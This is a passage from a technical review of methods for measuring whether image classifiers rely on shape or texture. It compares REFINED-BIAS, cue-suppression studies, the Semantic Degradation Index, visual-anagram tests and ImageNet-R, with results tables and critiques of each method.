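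Kim and colleagues report that ResNet-50's texture preference falls from 0.77 on cue-conflict images to 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS. The sensitivities they list give 0.50 instead of 0.49, a negligible difference. The table below shows some of their other results, and its last column is for cue-conflict images with the usual 16 categories.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Texture preference | Same, cue-conflict images |
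|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 78% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on stylized images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 41% | 63% |
| ResNet-50, trained on mixed and partly erased images | 0.85 | 0.68 | 44% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 54% | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 55% | 89% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 93% | 94% |

The BagNet is a useful check. It cannot see whole objects, and both tests give it a strong preference for texture.

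### Two verdicts on adversarial training

The tests' results differ most for adversarial training. On cue-conflict images, it raised shape preference more than methods designed to teach shape did. On REFINED-BIAS, the 12 adversarially trained networks showed no significant change in preference, and the one in the table did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both cues.

Kim and colleagues count this in favour of REFINED-BIAS, because they see no obvious reason why adversarial training should teach networks shape. But this expectation is not independent evidence, and *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial training did make CNNs more shape-biased.

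Both verdicts could also be right, because cue-conflict images measure which cue a network prefers, while REFINED-BIAS measures how well it does with each cue alone. That is closer to a measure of sufficiency, though Kim and colleagues call the ratio a preference. The imaginary classifier of ambulances and fire engines would seem to prefer lettering on a cue-conflict test and colour on a test like REFINED-BIAS.

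### Accuracy and the use of both cues

Earlier results on how shape bias relates to accuracy seemed contradictory. A higher shape bias tends to go with lower ImageNet accuracy among versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training, as Gavrikov and Keuper also found, but with higher accuracy among networks with different architectures.

Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 on REFINED-BIAS and found that accuracy rose with both shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity. For example, the network trained on mixed and partly erased images reached 79.7% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary version, and was better with both cues. On cue-conflict images, it preferred texture slightly more than the ordinary version did, which hides its improvement with shape.

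The correlation does not show that using both cues makes a network accurate, because a network that is better at recognising objects in general will probably also recognise more of them from contours or patches. The pattern also changes when the architecture varies. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches is more sensitive to texture than ResNet-152 (0.72 against 0.52) but less accurate on ImageNet (46% against 78%). Across the CNN designs, networks that process a larger area of the image at once tend to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture.

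### Does the choice of classes build in the balance?

REFINED-BIAS tests shape on objects with distinctive shapes and texture on objects with distinctive textures. Kim and colleagues also chose classes that CNNs could recognise from these cues. If test designers choose classes so that both cues are easy to recognise, an ordinary network is likely to score near 50%, however it classifies most photographs.

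The selection seems to matter a lot. CNNs trained on ImageNet correctly identified 46% of the shape images on average when they could choose any label. On the 2018 line drawings, which are also contours without texture, ResNet-50 got only 14% right with just 16 possible answers. Clearer drawings may explain some of the improvement, but an hourglass is also much easier to recognise from its outline than most objects.

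Kim and colleagues also tested classes without such distinctive cues. Four kinds of training had significantly increased shape preference on the distinctive classes, as they expected, but none did on the ambiguous ones. Adversarial training, which they expected to have no effect, now had a significant one. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. The same result could mean their findings don't extend to ordinary classes, for which neither shape nor texture alone is so informative.

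The original 16 categories also favour shape over texture. Researchers first chose them to test recognition of degraded images, so many have a rigid, easily recognised outline and a plain surface. A boat or car made of smooth metal, for example, has little texture to identify it.

Heinert and colleagues also separated the cues, but kept the original 16 categories. To isolate shape, they smoothed colours along edges but not across them, which removes texture and leaves the main contours. To isolate texture, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same picture. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, recognised 33% of the shape images and 85% of the texture images. On REFINED-BIAS, by contrast, ResNet-101 has a shape sensitivity of 0.66 and a texture sensitivity of 0.53.

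The two tests differ in their texture images as well as their classes. Each cell in Heinert and colleagues' texture images has about the area of a square 40 pixels wide, which is larger than the patches a BagNet needs to do well on ImageNet. Such a cell can contain an eye, a wheel or a piece of the background, all of which Kim and colleagues tried to exclude. The 85% therefore partly measures the use of local shape. REFINED-BIAS isolates texture better, but its 50% for ResNet-50 comes from 20 carefully chosen classes, so it is weak evidence that the network has no preference for texture on the rest of ImageNet.

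## Removing one cue at a time: are CNNs biased towards texture after all?

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network prefers, not how much it relies on each. To measure reliance, researchers can weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy the network loses. Burgert and colleagues did this in 2025 and concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that these losses are not directly comparable, because one alteration may damage the pictures more than another. After adjusting for the damage, they found that CNNs rely more on texture. Neither conclusion is secure, because both depend heavily on how the researchers removed shape. The disagreement is partly about words, since a small detail such as an animal's eye can count as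 local shape or as part of a texture.

### Four ways to alter a photograph

Burgert and colleagues used one alteration for each cue:

- **Global shape:** They cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine patches, each about 75 pixels wide.
- **Local shape:** They did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Its patches are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts also break up parts such as heads and wheels.
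- **Texture:** They smoothed the picture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to those of a similar colour. A black cat's fur becomes smooth, but its outline against a white wall stays fairly sharp because black and white pixels hardly mix.
- **Colour:** They converted the picture to greyscale.

They measure the share of its original accuracy that a network keeps. A network that classifies 95% of the original photographs correctly and 76% of the altered ones has kept 80%. They take a lower share to mean that the network relies more on the missing cue.

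The test used 800 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Burgert and colleagues chose the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of a photograph, either the original or one of the four altered versions, so nobody could recognise an altered picture from having seen the original. The timing followed the 2018 experiment, and participants could answer "not clear".

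For the networks, the researchers added the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in each category. They counted an answer as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability.

### What people and networks lost

The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

| Observer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
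|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter removed texture, and almost three quarters when the 6 by 6 shuffle removed local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture.

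The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but the modern recipe trains for longer and uses stronger augmentation, such as mixing pictures together and blanking out rectangles. It more than doubled the accuracy the network kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle, which is hard to reconcile with Kayyam's view that a CNN's architecture determines which cues it uses. But two other CNNs with modern training, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept only 24% and 22%, so training is probably not the only influence. A vision transformer trained on labels kept 64%, about the same as the modern ResNet-50. CLIP was the closest to people overall.

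Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, it kept 24% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle and 62% after smoothing. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, whose repeating patterns survive shuffling.

Smoothing therefore removed 38% of accuracy across all of ImageNet, compared with 20% on the 800 selected photographs. One likely reason is that the selected photographs were easy for ResNet-50. A network that is 99% confident can lose a lot of evidence before its confidence drops below half. The 16 broad categories also don't require fine distinctions, such as between two breeds of dog, where fur may matter most. The main experiment probably understates how much ResNet-50 depends on texture on ImageNet as a whole.

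### Why the losses are hard to compare

Burgert and colleagues checked the alterations with two simple scores. The texture score measures how much fine detail and small-scale contrast remains, and the shape score measures how well the edges match those of the original. At settings close to those in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score. The 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape score. Because the scores have different scales, these figures do not prove that the shuffle did more damage. But they give no reason to think the damage was equal, and a network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more from the shuffle.

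The filter also removes only some kinds of texture. It smooths fine, low-contrast detail such as fur, but tends to keep the strong edges of bold patterns such as a zebra's stripes. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some visible texture remains. The 80% that ResNet-50 kept was therefore measured with texture weakened rather than fully removed.

Shuffling also adds straight edges to the picture wherever it is cut. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines between shuffled patches onto unshuffled photographs. With a 4 by 4 grid, ResNet-50 scored 81% with the lines alone and 55% with full shuffling. With an 8 by 8 grid, it scored 54% and 7%. The lines alone may account for a third to a half of the drop in its score, though they also interrupt some of the object's real contours. They had much less effect on ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91% with the lines of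 the 8 by 8 grid and 35% with full shuffling.

Requiring the right category to receive more than half of the probability makes less difference. When the basic ResNet-50 only had to rank the right category first, it kept 36% instead of 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle, and 84% instead of 80% after smoothing.

Burgert and colleagues take the modern networks' smaller losses to mean that these networks rely less on local shape. But a network may also do well on shuffled pictures because its training images were cut up or partly blanked out, a possibility that Burgert and colleagues mention. Such a network could be better at using shape and still lose less when shape is damaged. This may explain why Kim and colleagues found either no significant change or a shift towards texture when they applied the measure to networks trained with methods meant to strengthen the use of shape.

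### Medical and satellite images

Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale conversion work on any kind of picture, unlike the cue-conflict test. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, reports in *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images* that the work began as an attempt to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images.

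Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, the researchers rescaled the results so that guessing counts as 0 and the original accuracy as 1:

share kept = (accuracy on altered images − accuracy from guessing) / (accuracy on original images − accuracy from guessing)

Suppose a network distinguishes two diseases with 90% accuracy, and with 70% accuracy after smoothing. Guessing would give 50%, so the network has kept 20 of its 40 points above guessing, or half.

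Smoothing reduced the accuracy of satellite models much more than that of models of everyday photographs, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas look like patterns from above. Converting the images to greyscale also reduced the satellite models' accuracy considerably. The medical models varied more, but most depended heavily on colour, which often matters for diagnosis in skin and tissue images. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy on tissue and blood-cell images, but had little effect on images of skin or the retina. Shuffling generally reduced accuracy less in both fields than on everyday photographs.

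In some cases, satellite models that started from a network already trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less from smoothing or greyscale, and up to 7% more from shuffling.

These comparisons between fields are more convincing than the comparison between shape and texture because they apply the same alteration to every dataset, so they don't assume that a filter and a shuffle are equally severe. They are still imperfect, because the same filter may remove more from a satellite image, where a house is only a few pixels wide, than from a close-up of a dog. But the differences are good evidence that a CNN's use of texture depends on what it has to classify.

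### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues' main objection is that the alterations do unequal damage. When an alteration lowers a network's accuracy, the network may rely heavily on the missing cue, or the alteration may have removed a lot of information that any classifier would need. They also show that the scores Burgert and colleagues used to check the alterations cannot distinguish between these explanations. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score, although everyone can still see what it shows.

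Their solution is to estimate how much each alteration blurs the differences between categories, then compare alterations that do equal damage. They call their estimate the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) and calculate it without using a neural network:

1. They describe each original and altered photograph with a long list of numbers. These come from wavelets, a mathematical tool that measures how strongly a picture varies at different scales and in different directions. They apply it to the whole picture, its quarters and its sixteenths.
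2. Using only the original photographs, they reduce the list to at most 512 numbers that capture most of the variation.
3. They find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. This gives a space with up to 15 dimensions, in which photographs of the same category lie close together.
4. They place the altered photographs in the same space and measure how well the categories are still separated.

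The separation is a ratio:

separation = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

For the scatter between categories, they take the squared distance from each category's mean to the mean of all images, multiply it by the number of images in the category, and add up the results. For the scatter within categories, they add up the squared distances from each image to its own category's mean. The index is then:

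SDI = 1 − (separation of altered images / separation of original images)

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated as before, and an SDI near 1 means they have almost merged.

In an invented example, the space has one dimension and the test has two photographs of cats and two of boats. The table gives each photograph's position before and after two alterations.

| Version | Cats | Boats | Scatter between | Scatter within | Separation | SDI |
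|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 2 | 8 and 10 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Blurred | 2 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Distorted | −1 and 3 | 7 and 11 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |

Blur moves the cats and boats closer together, while distortion spreads out each category. Each reduces the separation from 16 to 4, so each has an SDI of 0.75. If a network keeps 60% of its accuracy on the blurred photographs and 70% on the distorted ones, Jiang and colleagues would conclude that it relies more on texture than on shape.

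### The opposite verdict

Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs by the same procedure as Burgert and colleagues, but replaced both alterations. They removed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour. Shuffling adds artificial edges and mixes parts of the object with the background, so they used grid distortion instead, which stretches and squeezes the picture smoothly. They applied both alterations at many strengths and calculated the SDI and the share of accuracy kept at each strength.

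Jiang and colleagues tested five CNNs, and at similar SDI values all five were less accurate under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least as measured with these two alterations.

The adjustment for damage may not be what reversed the verdict. Before matching the SDI values, Jiang and colleagues tried each alteration at one typical strength, and four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur:

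| CNN | Accuracy kept, blur | Accuracy kept, distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| Inception-v3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |

The change of filter alone cannot explain the reversal. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under Gaussian blur, less than the 80% it kept under the bilateral filter but far more than the 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The order reverses only when distortion, at 72%, replaces the shuffle. The two studies may have used different copies of ResNet-50 and scored answers differently, but this is unlikely to account for the 44-point difference between distortion and the shuffle. Jiang and colleagues matched only blur and distortion, so it is unknown whether the original conclusion would hold if the shuffle and the bilateral filter were matched for damage.

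### Does the index measure the right damage?

The two new alterations also don't separate shape from texture very cleanly. Gaussian blur softens contours as well as textures. By one measure of how well edges match the original, it preserved 57%, while the bilateral filter in the earlier study preserved 86%. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from shape. Geirhos and colleagues had also found that networks trained on stylized images, which strongly prefer shape, were more sensitive to blur than ordinary ones. If sensitivity to blur measured reliance on texture, these networks should have been less sensitive.

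Grid distortion has the opposite weakness. It bends the outline of a cat but may leave the eyes and ears intact, so a network that relies on local shape could do well on distorted pictures. Jiang and colleagues support their choice by showing that distortion greatly lowers the two shape scores, but a five-pixel shift, which doesn't hide the object, can lower the same scores.

The SDI depends on the features used to calculate it. Wavelet measurements change when a detail moves, even if the detail is still easy to recognise. The SDI may therefore overstate the damage done by distortion, which mainly moves details. If so, the matched comparison pairs blur with a milder distortion, which makes texture look more important than it is. Jiang and colleagues got similar trends with three other measures of how well the categories are separated, but these don't test whether wavelets are the right features.

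Another concern is that they constructed the space from the same 800 photographs that serve as the undamaged baseline. With up to 512 numbers per photograph and only 50 photographs per category, some of the original separation is probably due to chance, so even a harmless alteration could reduce it. Constructing the space from one set of photographs and calculating the SDI on another would avoid this.

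Human accuracy is another rough measure of how much damage each alteration does. In the 2025 experiment, people kept 98% of their accuracy after smoothing and 76% after the 6 by 6 shuffle, so the shuffle was more damaging for them too. This fits the concern of Jiang and colleagues that different alterations may do unequal damage. But the share of accuracy ResNet-50 kept was 18 percentage points lower than people's after smoothing and 49 points lower after the shuffle. If human accuracy is a fair measure of the damage, ResNet-50 is still unusually sensitive to shuffling. Human accuracy isn't a neutral measure either, because people may be especially good at piecing together a broken shape.

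Jiang and colleagues caution that their result depends on the alterations, networks, photographs and features they chose, and that matching SDI values does not make two alterations equivalent. Their objection shows that the 2025 comparison could not establish which cue matters more, but their replacement has not established it either.

Both studies found that removing colour generally did little harm and that CLIP lost less accuracy than a standard ResNet-50. Jiang and colleagues also found that five vision transformers kept 84% of their accuracy on average under either blur or distortion at its typical strength, while the CNNs kept 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. They then used the networks' internal responses to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Altering the photographs given to the networks made the predictions worse, but less so for the transformers.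 Some of these transformers were trained very differently from the CNNs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

### Is an eye a shape or a texture?

Even a perfect measure of damage would not end the dispute, because researchers draw the line between texture and local shape in different places.

| Source | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | a region whose statistics are the same throughout | all contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form |
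| Burgert and colleagues | repeating patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail | spatial arrangement and contours, of the whole object or its parts |
| Kim and colleagues | a pattern that repeats within patches of several sizes | structure that does not repeat, in the whole object or its parts |

A patch 37 pixels wide can contain an eye, a beak or a few letters, and a single eye is not a texture under any of the three definitions. Yet Geirhos and colleagues cited the accuracy of BagNets, which see only small patches, as evidence that "local textures indeed provide sufficient information about object classes". The patches that Brendel and Bethge found most informative included eyes and beaks, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape, so the same accuracy can be used as evidence for either texture or local shape.

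The 2025 results also do not contradict the 2018 claim, which contrasted texture only with global shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept slightly less of its accuracy when smoothing weakened texture (80%) than when the 3 by 3 shuffle scrambled global shape (83%). Burgert and colleagues' finding conflicts with the stronger claim that CNNs recognise objects mainly by surface patterns and make little use of contours.

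The 6 by 6 shuffle does not remove all local shape either, because a detail such as an eye survives if no cut crosses it. Larger details are less likely to survive. A square detail 33 pixels wide fits inside a 37-pixel patch in only 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical ones, or about 2% of all positions. The figure is about a third for details 17 pixels wide and about 60% for those 9 pixels wide. The shuffle would therefore disrupt most of the input to a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, even though a BagNet cannot use the layout of the whole object. ResNet-50's large loss shows that it relies on details that the cuts break up, but not whether it also relies on how those details are arranged.

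These broken details are more likely to be shapes than textures, because fur cut in two still looks like fur but half an eye no longer looks much like an eye. The distinction is less clear for coarse patterns such as rows of windows or a leopard's spots, which repeat like a texture but are made up of elements with recognisable contours.

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more formal approach, which treats a texture as a sample from a random process whose statistics are the same at every position. Researchers can compare only some of these statistics, so they must choose ones that distinguish the classes they care about. If they record only average contrast and direction, a surface covered in buttons may count as the same texture as one covered in coins. Richer statistics distinguish the two because they capture the contours of a button. How much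 local shape a "texture" contains therefore depends partly on which statistics are measured.

The same experiment can lead to opposite descriptions. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trains a network on photographs and also trains it to imitate a second network, which learned from a camera that records changes in brightness and so mostly detects edges. With a modern training recipe, an ordinary ResNet-34 kept 71% of its accuracy when the patches of a 4 by 4 grid were shuffled, and the edge-taught version kept 53%. The paper attributes the ordinary network's higher score to its reliance on the texture inside the patches, and the other network's larger loss to its reliance on large-scale shape. Burgert and colleagues would instead count the recognisable parts inside those 56-pixel patches as local shape.

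## Visual anagrams: the same patches arranged as two objects

A visual anagram is a set of image patches that shows one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. In 2025, Doshi and colleagues used them to test 86 models on global shape without setting it against texture. Ordinary CNNs and vision transformers trained on labels did poorly, even those with a high shape bias. Several vision transformers trained without labels, or on images with captions, did nearly as well as people. A model's anagram score was also a much better predictor than its shape bias of how much it relied on the object in ImageNet-9.

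A visual anagram arranges the same pieces, cut along the same lines, into two different objects, so the arrangement is almost the only difference between the pictures. Shuffling photographs could not show whether ResNet-50 relies on how an object's details are arranged, because the cuts also break up the details. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez had already found that models with a nearly human shape bias could be fairly insensitive to this arrangement, which they call configural shape (*Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, 2024).

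### How one set of pieces becomes two animals

The method comes from Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, and uses a diffusion model. This kind of image generator starts from random noise, estimates which part of the picture is noise, and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. To make a wolf that turns into an elephant, the program repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the noise in the current picture, using the prompt for a wolf.
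2. It rearranges the pieces into the second order and estimates the noise again, using the prompt for an elephant.
3. It moves the pieces of the second estimate back to their first positions and combines the two estimates.
4. It removes some of the combined noise from the picture.

Each round makes the picture look slightly more like a wolf in one order and slightly more like an elephant in the other. The diffusion model learned from pictures with a particular kind of random noise, so the rearrangement must not change the noise's statistics. Moving pixels around meets this condition because it keeps their values the same, but averaging neighbouring pixels, as some programs do when they rotate a picture, changes the statistics.

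Doshi and colleagues divided a picture 256 pixels wide into a 4 by 4 grid of pieces, each 64 by 64 pixels. They made 72 pairs from nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. They prompted for paintings "with simple black paint texture on a grey background", so that fur or skin would not identify the animal.

### The Configural Shape Score

A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

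Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

With nine possible answers, guessing gets one picture right 1 time in 9 and both right 1 time in 81, or 1.2%.

Suppose a network adds up evidence from each piece separately and ignores where the pieces are. If the wolf's pieces give 4 units of evidence for "wolf" and 3 for "elephant", they give the same totals after the rearrangement. The network therefore labels both pictures "wolf" and gets no credit. Training it to ignore texture might reduce these totals to 2 and 1, but they would still be the same for both pictures. Shape bias, by contrast, rises whenever a network gives fewer texture answers.

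A network might still succeed without using the whole arrangement, because new local contours form where two pieces meet. BagNets are a useful test of this because they see only small patches, which can straddle the joins. The best of three BagNets named both animals in only about 4 of the 72 pairs, and Doshi and colleagues conclude that local features at the joins are not enough. The test covers only features up to 33 pixels wide, so some networks might still recognise a larger part, such as a head, that forms from two or three neighbouring pieces.

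### Which models can use the arrangement

The number of pairs in this table follows from the percentages.

| Model | Configural Shape Score | Pairs right, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.8% | 56 |

The two ViT-B/16 models are about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% for the one trained on labels and 75.0% for SigLIP, yet SigLIP got more than three times as many pairs right. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can use the arrangement of parts. ResNet-50 and the label-trained transformer differ by only five pairs, too few to rank them with confidence.

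For comparison, people in a small laboratory study saw each picture for 750 ms, followed by visual noise, and chose among nine icons. Doshi and colleagues describe the best models as approaching human performance, which they plot as a line on a chart without giving its value.

They attribute the high scores to training that links parts of a picture to the whole. DINOv2 learns to produce the same output for a small crop as a second network produces for a larger view, and models such as SigLIP learn to match pictures with captions that describe the whole scene. This explanation is plausible but untested. These models also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, which could account for the scores instead.

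Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures have limitations. A diffusion model produces only some of the possible arrangements, and the test covers whole objects rather than how each part is built up. The black paint may also be unfamiliar to networks trained on photographs, but this is probably not the main reason some models failed, since even models with low scores could name single anagram pictures. The small number of pairs is not a serious problem either. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the scores correlated at 0.99 with the original ones.

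### Shape bias can rise without better use of shape

Three kinds of training that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Doshi and colleagues tested training on stylized images in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and adversarial training in ResNet-50 at increasing strengths. They also tested sparsity, which passes on only the strongest responses in each layer.

The shape bias in this comparison is a corrected version that also takes account of how many shapes a network recognises:

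corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × share of all images named by shape)

In the earlier example of three invented networks, A and B both had a shape bias of 25%, although A named the shape on 240 of 1,200 images and B on only 30. The corrected scores, 22% for A and 8% for B, reflect this difference. But network C, which named as many shapes as A and fewer textures, gets 32%. The correction lowers the scores of networks that recognise little, but a network can still score higher by naming fewer textures.

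Across all 86 models, the corrected shape bias and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), in *Semantic Apertures*, found a similar pattern with different pictures. They took 600 photographs from 100 categories and reduced each object to its rim, dark regions and inner edges, drawn in black on grey. Choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 recognised 32.2% of these shapes, the version trained on stylized images 21.3%, and an adversarially trained version 12.4%. DINOv2 reached 55.4% and SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, 65.1%. The stylized and adversarial ResNets were also less accurate than the ordinary one on the original photographs, but they lost a larger share of their accuracy on the shapes than it did. The shapes keep many local contours, so the result is more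 about shape in general than about how parts are arranged.

In a harder version, the shape was an opening in a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through it. On 498 of these pictures, with ten options each, people chose correctly 69.9% of the time. Two chat models from 2026, gemini-3.8-flash and gpt-6-luna, scored 79.3% and 51.6%, respectively.

### Finding the intact picture among scrambled ones

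In the odd-one-out test by Wen and colleagues, networks had to find an intact photograph among scrambled versions of it. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images did worse than the ordinary one. An algorithm makes each scrambled version by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the statistics of a CNN's filter responses match those of the photograph. Style transfer copies textures on the same principle.

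Wen and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on mixtures of images, including one in which the scrambled pictures formed 1,000 extra classes. All figures are percentages.

| Training images | Odd-one-out test | Stylized photographs, top-1 | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 69.4 | 26.1 | 76.1 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 73.3 | 52.2 | 78.1 |
| Photographs and scrambled images | 98.6 | 24.9 | 77.7 |
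| All three | 98.7 | 52.2 | 77.8 |

Adding stylized images doubled accuracy on stylized photographs but raised the odd-one-out score by only four points. Adding scrambled images did the reverse. Robustness to changes in style is therefore largely separate from sensitivity to global layout. Maps of influential pixels suggest how a network can be robust to style without being sensitive to layout. After training on stylized images, ResNet-50 often relied on a single detail that survives a change of style, such as an owl's eye.

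The 98.6% is weaker evidence that the network learned to use global shape. It trained on pictures made with nearly the same scrambling algorithm as the test pictures, so it may have learned to detect traces of the algorithm.

The odd-one-out test and the anagrams also give conflicting results for masked autoencoders, vision transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. One scored 93.7% on the odd-one-out test, higher than people did. But Doshi and colleagues think that filling in pixels is not enough by itself to make a model rely strongly on how the parts are arranged. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can detect a broken layout without being able to name the object.

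### Long-range links in the middle layers

In a vision transformer, information about the arrangement has to pass between patches through attention. Doshi and colleagues blocked some of these links to observe the effect in DINOv2, which divides a picture into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one layer at a time, they let each patch receive information either only from patches within one or two steps or only from patches further away. The separate summary the model uses for its answer could still draw on every patch.

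Restricting attention to nearby patches greatly reduced the Configural Shape Score, most of all in the middle layers, while restricting it to distant patches made little or no difference. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, though its score was also much lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

The first restriction is much more severe than the second. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two horizontal or vertical steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself, so the first restriction removes at least 243 possible sources of information and the second removes at most 13. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of near and distant patches. Two steps cover only 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram piece, so "long-range" here need not mean across the whole animal.

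The evidence about the middle layers is stronger, because the same restriction did less harm in early and late layers. The researchers also tested four sizes of DINOv2, blocking links beyond two steps in every layer before or after a chosen point. The model's final summary of the picture again changed most when the middle layers were affected.

A comparison of the models' internal responses, which includes CNNs, fits this account. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, the two pictures of an anagram produced similar responses because they shared pieces. Past the middle layers, the responses to two wolves made from different pieces became more alike, and by the last layers shared pieces no longer made responses more similar. In ResNet-50, a CNN, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses throughout the network.

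To use the arrangement, a model must also retain each patch's position. Wen and colleagues found that a small network could predict a patch's position from its internal description less accurately in deeper layers of a vision transformer trained on labels. Position remained much easier to predict in a masked autoencoder. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar contrast between DINOv2 and a label-trained ViT-B/16. DINOv2 preserved the two-dimensional layout through its middle layers while adding information about each patch's surroundings, whereas the ViT-B/16 had lost most of one dimension by mid-depth.

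Some versions of ViT-B/16 trained on labels also improved on the standard model's score of 23.6%. The standard model learns a separate code for each absolute position, while these versions use codes for the relative positions of patches and scored from 38.9% to 52.8%. Architecture therefore seems to matter for this ability, although differences in training between the versions could explain some of the gain.

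### Shape bias and background reliance are different weaknesses

Doshi and colleagues compared both scores with the models' results on other tests. One test used ImageNet-9 to measure how much a model relies on the object rather than the background. Another swapped the phase of the image, the part of the signal that determines where edges lie. The table shows the correlations across the 86 models.

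| Other test | Configural Shape Score | Corrected shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Use of the object on ImageNet-9 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Dependence on phase | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Shape bias accounts for about 10% of the variation in how much models rely on the object on ImageNet-9, while the Configural Shape Score accounts for about 58%. Texture preference and background reliance are therefore not one general weakness for shortcuts, and correcting one will not necessarily correct the other. Adversarial training, for example, raises shape bias but did not shrink the background gap.

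The stronger correlation does not show that using the arrangement of parts makes a model ignore the background. Many of the 86 models are variants of the same few designs, and better training could improve both abilities separately. The result may also depend on how researchers measure how much a model uses the object. DINOv2 ViT-B is far more accurate than ResNet-50 on anagrams and more accurate on random backgrounds, yet the two have the same background gap.

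## ImageNet-R: drawings, toys and sculptures of ImageNet objects

ImageNet-R is a set of 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as a cartoon lighthouse or a plush panda. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020, ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object and 63.9% of the renditions. They took their results as support for the hypothesis that classifiers rely heavily on texture. But a rendition usually changes an object's outline, colours and surroundings as well as its texture, so we can't tell from the error rate alone which change caused the errors.

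### Collecting the renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues searched for pictures, mainly on Flickr, by combining the name of a class with a medium, as in "lighthouse cartoon". The media included paintings, embroidery, graffiti, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys and video games. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the pictures that showed the object. Graduate students then checked these and removed any with a wrong label or more than one possible label.

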